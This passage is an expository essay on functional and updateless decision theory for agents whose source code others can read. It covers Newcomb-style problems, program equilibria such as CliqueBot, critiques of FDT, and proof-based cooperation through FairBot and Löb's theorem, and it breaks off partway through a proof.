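# Formalising functional and updateless decision theory for agents whose code others can read

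## Choosing when others can read your program

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts whose results are uncertain. Its two standard rules are causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks acts by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks them by how good the news of each act would be. The two rankings agree in most everyday choices but differ when someone has predicted the choice and already acted on the prediction. Philosophers have argued over such cases since Robert Nozick published the first in 1969. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are newer proposals meant to handle these cases better.

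Near-perfect prediction is mostly a thought experiment between people, but it may be possible between programs. Anyone who has a program's source code can copy it, run it beforehand on the input it will receive, or reason about it line by line. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) start from this difference in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, where a party that knows an AI agent's code may be able to simulate the agent and so predict its actions accurately. A readable agent is a program that other parties can inspect in this way.

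### Two copies of one program

Suppose two machines in separate rooms run the same deterministic program on the same input. Each must cooperate or defect once, and they exchange no messages. Each cell of the table lists the first machine's payoff first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each machine gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if it defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither machine gains by switching alone, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

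But the machines are copies and always make the same move, so two of the four cells can't occur. The argument for cooperating is that both machines get 2 if the program cooperates and 0 if it defects. The argument for defecting is that the machines are isolated, so the first machine's move has no influence on the second's, and a machine gets 1 more by defecting whichever move the other makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out both arguments and reports that each still has committed defenders, despite all the technical work on them.

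EDT and CDT turn these two arguments into formulas. Both rules tell an agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility, and they differ only in the probabilities they use:

EDT: value of act a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: value of act a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The sums run over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of each. P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome, given the news that the agent does a. The operator do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain that it changes the agent's model of the world by setting the act to a, recomputing everything the act causes, and leaving the rest as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes older alternatives to Pearl's operator, such as David Lewis's version, in which the agent averages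 over hypotheses about what depends causally on its acts.

Let q be the probability that the two machines' moves match, whichever move the first one makes. Under EDT, cooperation is worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 and defection is worth 3(1 − q) = 3 − 3q, so EDT recommends cooperation whenever q is above two thirds. For exact copies, q is 1, so cooperation is worth 2 and defection 0. CDT instead uses a fixed probability p that the other machine cooperates. Cooperation is then worth 3p − 1 and defection 3p, so defection is better by 1 for every p.

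### Newcomb's problem

Nozick's case, which he named after the physicist William Newcomb, has the same structure. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. If p is its probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the agent takes both. A predictor who can follow this reasoning will nearly always have left the opaque box empty.

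Adding 1 to every payoff in the table above shows that the copies face the same problem. The addition changes no comparison, and each machine now chooses between an opaque box, which holds 3 if the other machine cooperates and nothing if it defects, and that box plus a sure 1.

Causal theorists usually answer the complaint that their agents end up poor by saying that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They can concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor looks, while insisting that the act of taking one box is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that the problem rewards irrationality. They agree that a predictor who paid only agents that pick the alphabetically first option by rule would be unfair, because she would be rewarding a method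 of deciding, but Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision. This seems right about fairness, but a causal theorist can accept that the test is fair and still say that taking both boxes would have gained the agent an extra $1,000.

EDT also has problems. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A simple EDT agent will refrain from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though refraining does nothing to prevent cancer. Defenders of EDT have answers to this example. A readable agent faces a further difficulty because EDT's formula uses P(o | a), which is undefined when the probability of a is zero. If a program can work out from its own code that it will defect, it assigns cooperation probability zero, and EDT then has no value for cooperation to compare with the value of defection.

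An FDT agent chooses the output its decision function should give wherever anyone computes or predicts that function. It therefore cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion neither computes nor predicts its decision function. UDT adds that the agent should choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, using its prior beliefs without updating them on what it has observed. Both statements are informal, and most of the difficulty is in making them exact.

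### Program games

The machines above were assumed to be copies. In a program game, each player instead chooses a program to submit. Each program receives the text of the others as input and returns an action, and the players get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions. If players 1 and 2 submit programs p₁ and p₂, player 1 receives u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by switching programs while the others keep theirs.

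Preston McAfee studied this setting in 1984, followed by Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Ariel Rubinstein (1998). Tennenholtz (2004) gave it its name and general definition in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Later authors also use the term open-source games, including Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They count as a program any commitment device the other side can inspect, including software code, the weights of a trained model, company bylaws and a constitution.

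Programs that read each other may never finish, and then the game has no outcome. Tennenholtz avoids this by allowing only programs without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions another convention, counting a program that never halts as having defected. A program may also need to refer to its own source code. The rules can supply that code, but they do not have to, because a programmer can write a quine, a program that reconstructs its own source code. Roughly, it stores a template of itself with a gap and fills the gap with the template.

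### CliqueBot

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each arrived at essentially the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

```
if other_program == this_program: cooperate
else: defect
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies. If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the switcher gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of a game whose only ordinary equilibrium is mutual defection. CliqueBot doesn't have to predict anything, because it only compares the text of the two programs.

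Readable code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which the players pick definite actions remains an equilibrium in the program game, with each player submitting a program that always plays its equilibrium action. No program can earn more than 0 against one that always defects.

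CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text rather than behaviour. If one programmer adds a comment, which a computer ignores when it runs the code, the two programs still follow identical instructions. But each defects because the files differ, and both players' payoffs fall from 2 to 0. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine a second community that writes its own slightly different CliqueBot. The two versions always defect against each other, though each was written to cooperate with programs like itself. A programmer can add a list of acceptable variants, but Barasz and colleagues object that all the judging of whom to trust then happens outside the program. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, goes somewhat beyond requiring identical programs with a "kin recognition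 player", which cooperates if and only if its opponent is kin to it, and proves that such a program exists.

Analysing an opponent's code has been harder in practice than these constructions suggest. In 2013 Benja Fallenstein reported on a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament whose entrants received each other's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), program analysis proved so fragile there that the top finishers ignored the opponent's code. One contest cannot show what better analysis would achieve, but this one shows that access to a program's code is far from enough to understand it.

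### What the folk theorem permits

CliqueBot is one instance of a general result. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can give exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of the players' strategies, which may be independently randomised, produces them. They are individually rational if every player gets at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. In a repeated game, the threat of future punishment deters players from deviating. Here the game is played only once, and players are deterred because the other programs can read their code and respond to it.

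The proof extends CliqueBot. All players submit the same program text, which contains each player's assigned strategy and, for each player, a punishment that holds that player to its minimax value. Each program compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its assigned strategy; if player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing player i. A player who deviates alone therefore gets at most its minimax value, which is no higher than the agreed payoff.

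In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the minimax value is 0, since a player can always defect. Let the first player cooperate with probability x and the second with probability y. Their expected payoffs are 3y − x and 3x − y, and the theorem covers every x and y for which neither is negative. This includes mutual cooperation, but also an arrangement in which the first player always cooperates and the second does so half the time, for payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. The first player cannot improve on this alone, because the second player's program defects if the first player's program changes at all. The theorem therefore gives little guidance on which program to write, since it allows a whole region of equilibria, some with very unequal payoffs. In this construction, all of them also require the players to agree on the exact text of a program.

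### The designer's question and the agent's question

Which program a designer should submit is a separate question from which rule an agent should use to choose once it is running. People often mistake answers to the first for answers to the second.

The designer acts before anyone has read any code. Her program's text then goes to the opponent and affects what the opponent does through ordinary causation. A designer who follows CDT and expects to meet CliqueBot will submit CliqueBot, because that earns her 2 and anything else earns at most 0. On this view, a conditional strategy is an algorithm that defines a kind of player, rather than an intention that the player might drop when it is time to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view to Peter Danielson and J. V. Howard.

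The running agent is in a different position, because the opponent already has its code. If it reasons by CDT, it assumes that its move cannot affect the opponent's and defects, and a competent reader of its code will have predicted this. So a designer who uses CDT would choose not to build an agent that runs on CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the theory, since an agent following CDT would stop using it for future dilemmas of this kind, though not for any already under way. Some causal theorists accept this inconsistency over time because they think CDT is right about each act. The main disagreement is over whether an act is rational because it comes from the disposition that it was best to have. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is, and orthodox causal theorists think it is not.

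In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known opponent, the designer can wire in a suitable commitment, and answering only her question avoids the quarrel. But the designer of a general-purpose agent cannot list the games and opponents in advance. She has to submit a rule for choosing, so her question includes the agent's question as well.

### Six demands on a formal theory

A theory that readable agents could actually use has to meet six demands, and CliqueBot satisfies only some of them.

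1. It must say what would follow from an output that the program does not give. A deterministic program that defects on some input does so as a matter of logic. To suppose that it cooperates is like supposing, in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Such a supposition leads to a logical counterfactual, and a program that weighs its options needs one for every option it will reject.

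2. It must settle mutual reading without endless recursion. If each program simulates the other to see what it does, the simulated program starts a simulation of its own, and neither finishes. Some pairs have no consistent answer at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out: one player means to match the other, who means to do the opposite. Two players who both mean to match have two consistent answers and no way to pick one.

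3. It must recognise programs that behave alike but are written differently. CliqueBot fails here. No algorithm can succeed for every pair of programs, by a classical result in computability theory, so a theory has to say which differences it can see past.

4. It must work with limited computation and learned beliefs. The calculations above gave the agent correct probabilities for free. A real program has a finite time in which to decide, and has to learn what it believes about its opponents.

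5. It must resist exploitation by readers. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot passes this test. A program that always cooperates does not, and any reader who notices can hold it to −1. Readers may also look for other openings, such as code that gives in to threats.

6. It must apply to trained networks. A network's weights are a program in the formal sense, but Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Often the other side does not even have the weights. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, since an outsider may only be able to query a deployed model, or may know little more than its model family. CliqueBot could compare two files of weights byte by byte, but a little further training of one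 network would be enough to make the two defect.

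## FDT as an intervention on the decision function

A decision theory for agents with readable code must define what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not in fact give. Functional decision theory (FDT) does this by applying Pearl's do operator to the node for the output of the agent's decision function, whereas causal decision theory applies it to the node for the agent's act. The FDT agent's graph has an arrow from the decision function's output node to every place where something computes or predicts the function.

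### The definition

Let P be the agent's probabilities, G its graph, x what it has observed and U its utility. Yudkowsky and Soares define the two rules as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[U | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[U | do(F(P, G, x) = a)]

In the agent's model, the variable F(P, G, x) represents what the FDT procedure outputs on exactly those inputs. The model therefore contains a variable that refers to the model itself. This self-reference is harmless because a program can name the result of a calculation before knowing it, and can reconstruct its own text as a quine does. To decide, the agent calculates the expected utility of setting F to each possible output and returns the output with the highest.

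CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. A CDT agent that sees x conditions its probabilities on x. An FDT agent leaves its probabilities unchanged and uses x to pick the node it intervenes on, F(P, G, x). If it had seen y, it would have intervened on F(P, G, y).

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that the arrows represent subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on it, even if neither affects the other. For example, two working calculators adding the same numbers show the same sum, and if that sum were different, both displays would change. Causal dependence is a special case, since what a scribe copies from a calculator's display also depends on the sum. Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one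 in Tokyo.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a more general operator that revises an agent's beliefs to suppose that any given logical sentence is true, but they did not know how to define one. Instead, they give the agent its graph as an input, as CDT does, and apply Pearl's do operator to it.

### Copies, near-copies and a letter about termites

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies, arrows run from F to both machines' moves, so setting F sets both moves. The FDT agent therefore cooperates and gets a payoff of 2 instead of 0.

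The same graph can represent uncertainty about whether the twin runs the same function. Suppose the second machine does so with probability c, and otherwise runs something unrelated that cooperates with probability s. Cooperation is then worth 3c + 3(1 − c)s − 1 and defection 3(1 − c)s, so the FDT agent cooperates whenever c is above one third. The agent needs to know c but not s, and much of the trouble with FDT comes from needing c.

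EDT also recommends cooperating with a copy, but it disagrees with FDT in XOR blackmail, a case Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may then send her a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not.

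After receiving the letter, an EDT agent pays because it reasons that paying would mean no termites and a loss of $1,000, while refusing would mean termites and a loss of $1,000,000. In the FDT agent's graph, F has arrows to the payment and to the sending of the letter, but not to the termites. If p is the prior probability of termites, a disposition to pay has an expected cost of $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), and a disposition to refuse has an expected cost of $1,000,000p. The FDT agent therefore refuses, as does a CDT agent.

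### Two changes at once

FDT alters CDT in two ways, so it is hard to see which alteration produces a given verdict. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, pull them apart. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the policy to the act and also to the way the predictor predicts, and from there to the prediction. The act and the prediction together determine the utility. The three theories then become three calculations on one graph:

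EDT: E[U | Act = a, Obs = o]

CDT: E[U | do(Act = a), Obs = o]

FDT: E[U | do(Policy = π)]

An EDT agent takes one box because its act is evidence about its policy, which is in turn evidence about the prediction. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from policy to act. The act is then no longer evidence about the policy or the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent intervenes on the policy, which is upstream of both the act and the prediction.

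When twins get their policies from the same source code, changing one twin's policy could mean two things. It could mean altering the compiled program on that twin's machine, which leaves the other twin's policy unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues call this physical causation, the kind Pearl had in mind. It could also mean changing how the source code compiles everywhere, which changes the other twin's policy too. They call a graph with arrows for this second kind of effect logical-causal, and they read FDT as CDT with policies in place of acts and logical causation in place of physical causation.

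### Transparent Newcomb

A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows what each change does. The predictor, still right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees that the second box is full.

When the second box is full, CDT and EDT agents both compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. The EDT agent can already see the money, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. An FDT agent compares policies instead. If its policy is to take only the second box when that box is full, it gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99, and otherwise finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000, for an expected $990,010. If its policy is to take both boxes when the second is full, it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The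 FDT agent therefore takes only the second box when it is full.

MacDermott and colleagues call this feature updatelessness. An updateless agent scores whole policies and does so without conditioning on what it has seen. Both parts are necessary. An agent that scored policies after conditioning on the full box would still take both boxes. An agent can be updateless or not, and there are three ways of computing expected utility, which gives six theories.

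| Theory | What the agent does in its graph | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on act and observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets act, conditions on observation, physical graph | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets act, conditions on observation, logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
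| Updateless CDT | Sets policy, physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets policy, logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Transparent Newcomb using only physical causation, because the agent's policy was already in place when the predictor examined it. It defects against a twin because it cannot physically affect the twin's policy. Updateful FDT takes both boxes in Transparent Newcomb and cooperates with the twin. So FDT's one-boxing in the transparent case comes from updatelessness, and its cooperation with a twin comes from logical causation.

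Updateless EDT matches FDT in every column and needs no logical graph. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, since the two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers regard as poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. The result is attractive for building agents, but it rests on a few examples rather than a proof.

In the transparent case, it matters whether the problem says that the predictor forecasts the agent's act or its policy. Suppose the predictor had to forecast the act, and the agent's policy was to take one box if and only if the million was missing. Every forecast would then be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by making predictions depend on the policy instead of the act. Someone who has a program's code can make such a prediction by running the program on the input "the box is full".

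### Where the arrows come from

An EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents and recording what they saw, did and received. A CDT agent needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor cannot foresee, and an updateless CDT agent needs one that assigns policies at random. Nobody has described an experiment that would reveal what would follow if every instance of a function gave an output other than its actual one. No one can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out from observation what depends on a function's output is perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) also call for a theory of logical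 counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

Having the source code does not close the gap. One can write FDT as a search over programs, with the environment itself a program that takes a policy as its argument:

```
def twin_dilemma(policy):
    mine = policy()
    theirs = policy()
    return payoff(mine, theirs)
```

An FDT agent tries each available policy and keeps the one with the highest payoff. A CDT agent behaves as if it could overwrite `mine` after both calls had finished. The code represents logical dependence as one function called twice, which means the programmer had already decided, when writing the third line, that the opponent computes the same function. If the opponent's file has different text, the programmer must choose between `theirs = policy()` and `theirs = other_program()`, and FDT has no rule for choosing. No known procedure takes two source files, or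 two sets of network weights, and returns the logical dependencies between them.

### Supposing the impossible

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact outputs one-boxing, then supposing that it outputs two-boxing would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million and that it holds a round square. Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised beliefs would still be probabilities, since the agent would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they refute. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill adds that the nearest world in which a sum has a different answer may well contain no atoms.

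The best answer is that the graph version derives nothing from a false statement. The operator replaces one value and recomputes along the arrows, which gives an ordinary probability distribution. Absurd consequences, such as round squares, follow only if the graph has arrows leading to them. This rescues the formula, but a similar objection applies to the choice of arrows. Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes a different output on one problem may hold fixed its outputs on other problems. If it may not, it could end up choosing an act here because of the advantages of a different act somewhere else. The definition doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify whether an arrow joins F on one input to F on another.

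Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical, noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. The comparison fits an agent that has not yet worked out its own output, but it is less helpful for an agent that can already prove what it will do. When UDT is formulated as a search for proofs about the agent's own output, the agent tries to derive the missing consequences from proofs instead of from a given graph.

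Schwarz wonders why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is possible. But the table above suggests that treating this supposition as a causal intervention on the agent's own policy in a physical graph would produce updateless CDT, which defects against its twin. Treating it as evidence would produce something close to updateless EDT.

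### Which function a program computes

MacAskill's deepest objection is that whether two physical processes compute the same function depends on how someone interprets their outputs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, but if the foreign convention is reversed, the two calculators do the same thing. Whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm then also depends on interpretation, so FDT gives no definite advice. The problem is worse under most theories of physical computation, which allow a single process to implement many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's calculation, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along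 with its choice.

Behaviour is easier to compare between readable programs than between calculators. The rules of a program game fix the programming language and which output counts as cooperation, so whether two programs return the same action on every input is a definite mathematical fact, even if no algorithm can always discover it. But FDT needs a stricter relation than matching behaviour. Suppose an FDT agent meets a program that consists of the single instruction "cooperate". If the FDT agent cooperates, the two behave identically, but the simple program would have cooperated whatever the FDT agent did, so the FDT agent would do better to defect. Requiring identical text would be too strict, as CliqueBot's trouble with comments showed, and nobody has defined the intermediate relation that FDT needs.

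MacAskill describes a related oddity. Suppose a physical process, like the lesion, causes both a tendency to take one box and the money in the box. FDT treats this as mere correlation and recommends taking two boxes. If an onlooker instead examines the process and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends taking one. A series of cases connects these two, with the onlooker understanding slightly more in each, and somewhere in the series a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation. If the agent assigned a probability, like c above, to the onlooker computing its function, the expected utilities would change gradually. The agent would still switch at some threshold, as any maximiser does, but it would be nearly indifferent there. This helps only if there is a fact about whether the onlooker computes the agent's function.

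### Predictors that never look inside

Most ways of predicting what someone will do do not involve their algorithm. In MacAskill's example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. That correlation does not depend on the agent's decision function, so on the natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the case for one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor makes its prediction. FDT's defenders can accept the recommendation, as Abram Demski suggested to him.

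Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, supports that reply, although he defends CDT. With the usual payoffs, EDT favours one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and Neal argues that someone could achieve this today by sorting people into categories. But if a contestant knows that the predictor asked her only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, which puts her in something like the transparent version. Neal holds that taking both boxes is plainly rational when a participant knows nothing else that bears on the accuracy of the prediction. He introduces a simpler "impersonal" Newcomb problem to carry over causal intuitions from everyday decisions.

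Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction is different because it would require simulating the participant's thoughts. The participant could not then tell whether she was the real one or the simulation, so CDT would also recommend taking one box. Suppose an agent gives each possibility probability one half and cares about what the real participant receives. Taking one box causes a gain of $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and a loss of $1,000 if it is not, for an expected gain of $499,500.

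The possibility of being a simulation brings CDT and FDT close together for people. They still differ for programs, because a reader may be able to prove what a program will do without running it, as with a program whose only instruction is "take one box". If the reader never ran the agent, the agent has no reason to suspect that it is a simulation, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. An FDT agent would still take one box, provided its graph has an arrow from its function to the conclusion of the reader's proof.

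### Bombs and blackmail

MacAskill's best-known case, Bomb, has two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices again.

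FDT recommends Left, while CDT and EDT both recommend Right. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time, whereas the only downside of a policy of taking Left is a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, so Left is better for any agent that values its life at less than $10²⁶. FDT's recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle that MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act will bring should take the act with the highest payoff.

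The defence is that an agent with this policy almost never sees the bomb, and that judging the policy by the one run in 10²⁴ where the predictor failed ignores all the runs in which it saved $100. FDT's verdict also depends on the predictor's extremely low error rate. An agent that values its life at $10 million would take Right under FDT if that rate rose above about one in 100,000. The verdict depends, too, on what the simulated agent saw. If the predictor showed the simulated agent an empty Left box, she computed the function on a different input, so an FDT agent facing a real bomb can take Right without changing what she computed.

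None of this removes the disagreement, because MacAskill's agent knows that it is in the exceptional run. The defence gives a strong reason to install the policy beforehand but only a weak reason to follow it once the bomb is in view. One recent essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that decision theory covers only the choice made with the bomb in view, and that how to program an AI is a separate subject. A designer of readable agents does not need to settle that dispute over terms, but she should know that her agent will, very rarely, choose an option it knows will destroy it.

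In Schwarz's less lurid version, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, once, and you are certain never to be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers rarely threaten agents who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding the threat isn't one of your options. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. But FDT recommends refusing less often than the example suggests. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and a payer always receives the threat, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens a known refuser less than once in a million times. If the blackmailer threatens known refusers more often than that, FDT recommends paying.

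In another of his cases, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent in his place. A defender of FDT can question whether father and son ran the same function, because F takes all of an agent's beliefs as input. If they did, the case has the same structure as Transparent Newcomb, and people will disagree about it in the same way.

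Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others. If each twin values the other's payoff as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each, a mixed outcome 2 and mutual defection 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. But such an agent also cooperates with a program that always defects, so it is exploitable in the sense set out earlier, which is a drawback when others can read its code. Schwarz grants that the agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours. Programs that others can copy and run may face them much more often.

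### What it means to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by claiming that FDT agents end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one counts utility. Once the threat has arrived, the CDT agent does better by paying. Over a lifetime, the FDT agent may do better by attracting fewer threats, unless it lives among people who punish FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, but they concede that they cannot yet define fairness. For example, a game could fine anyone who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would act. The game responds only to behaviour, yet that FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win.

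*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines an explicit score for decision theories. Each variable in its models is a function of its causes and a random term, and an agent is one setting ε of all the random terms. U(a, ε) is the utility that agent ε would get if an intervention set its act to a. A theory's score is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made the whole population follow it.

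Sjölander defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect across the population. He then proposes personal decision theory (PDT), under which each agent picks the act that maximises its own expected U(a, ε), according to its own model. The two theories can lead to different choices when the same act affects people differently. Suppose smoking gives 60% of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while not smoking does the reverse. If all agents have correct models, CDT agents all smoke and average 0.6, while PDT agents each choose the act that gives them a utility of 1, so they average 1.

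He proves that no theory scores higher than PDT if agents' models are correct and an agent's decision theory affects its utility only through the act it chooses. With a correct model, each PDT agent obtains the largest U(a, ε) available to it, so the average utility is at least as large as under any other choice of acts. The assumption that models are correct is very strong, since it requires every agent to know exactly what each act would bring it.

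Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the agent's theory can influence the prediction, which determines whether the opaque box contains the large sum. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. PDT and CDT agents take both boxes, EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough, and EDT scores higher when Δ is greater than x/z, which is 0.001 for sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories the same if they prescribe the same act for everyone, so a population of one-boxing FDT agents would score the same as the EDT population. If the predictor knows nothing about the agents' theories, Δ is zero and the two-boxers get $1,000 more. If she can read their code, Δ may be close to 1.

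## Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

To use FDT, someone has to say beforehand which other programs depend on the agent's decision function. A program can do without that judgement if it searches for a proof of what its opponent will do. It then responds to the opponent's behaviour, whereas CliqueBot responds only to the opponent's text. The simplest example is FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues define roughly as follows:

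```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot": cooperate
    else: defect
```

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express claims about programs and proofs because both are strings of symbols, and one can encode any string as a number. For example, the sentence □φ, read "φ is provable", means that some number encodes a PA proof of φ.

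FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, since PA proves only true statements and so cannot prove that the program will cooperate. The case of two FairBots is harder because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end.

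### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The formula □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true, so anyone who trusts PA believes it for every φ. But PA can prove the formula only when it can prove φ itself. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

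Now take two FairBots, written differently. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does.
2. □A → B. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines lines 1 and 2.
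4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
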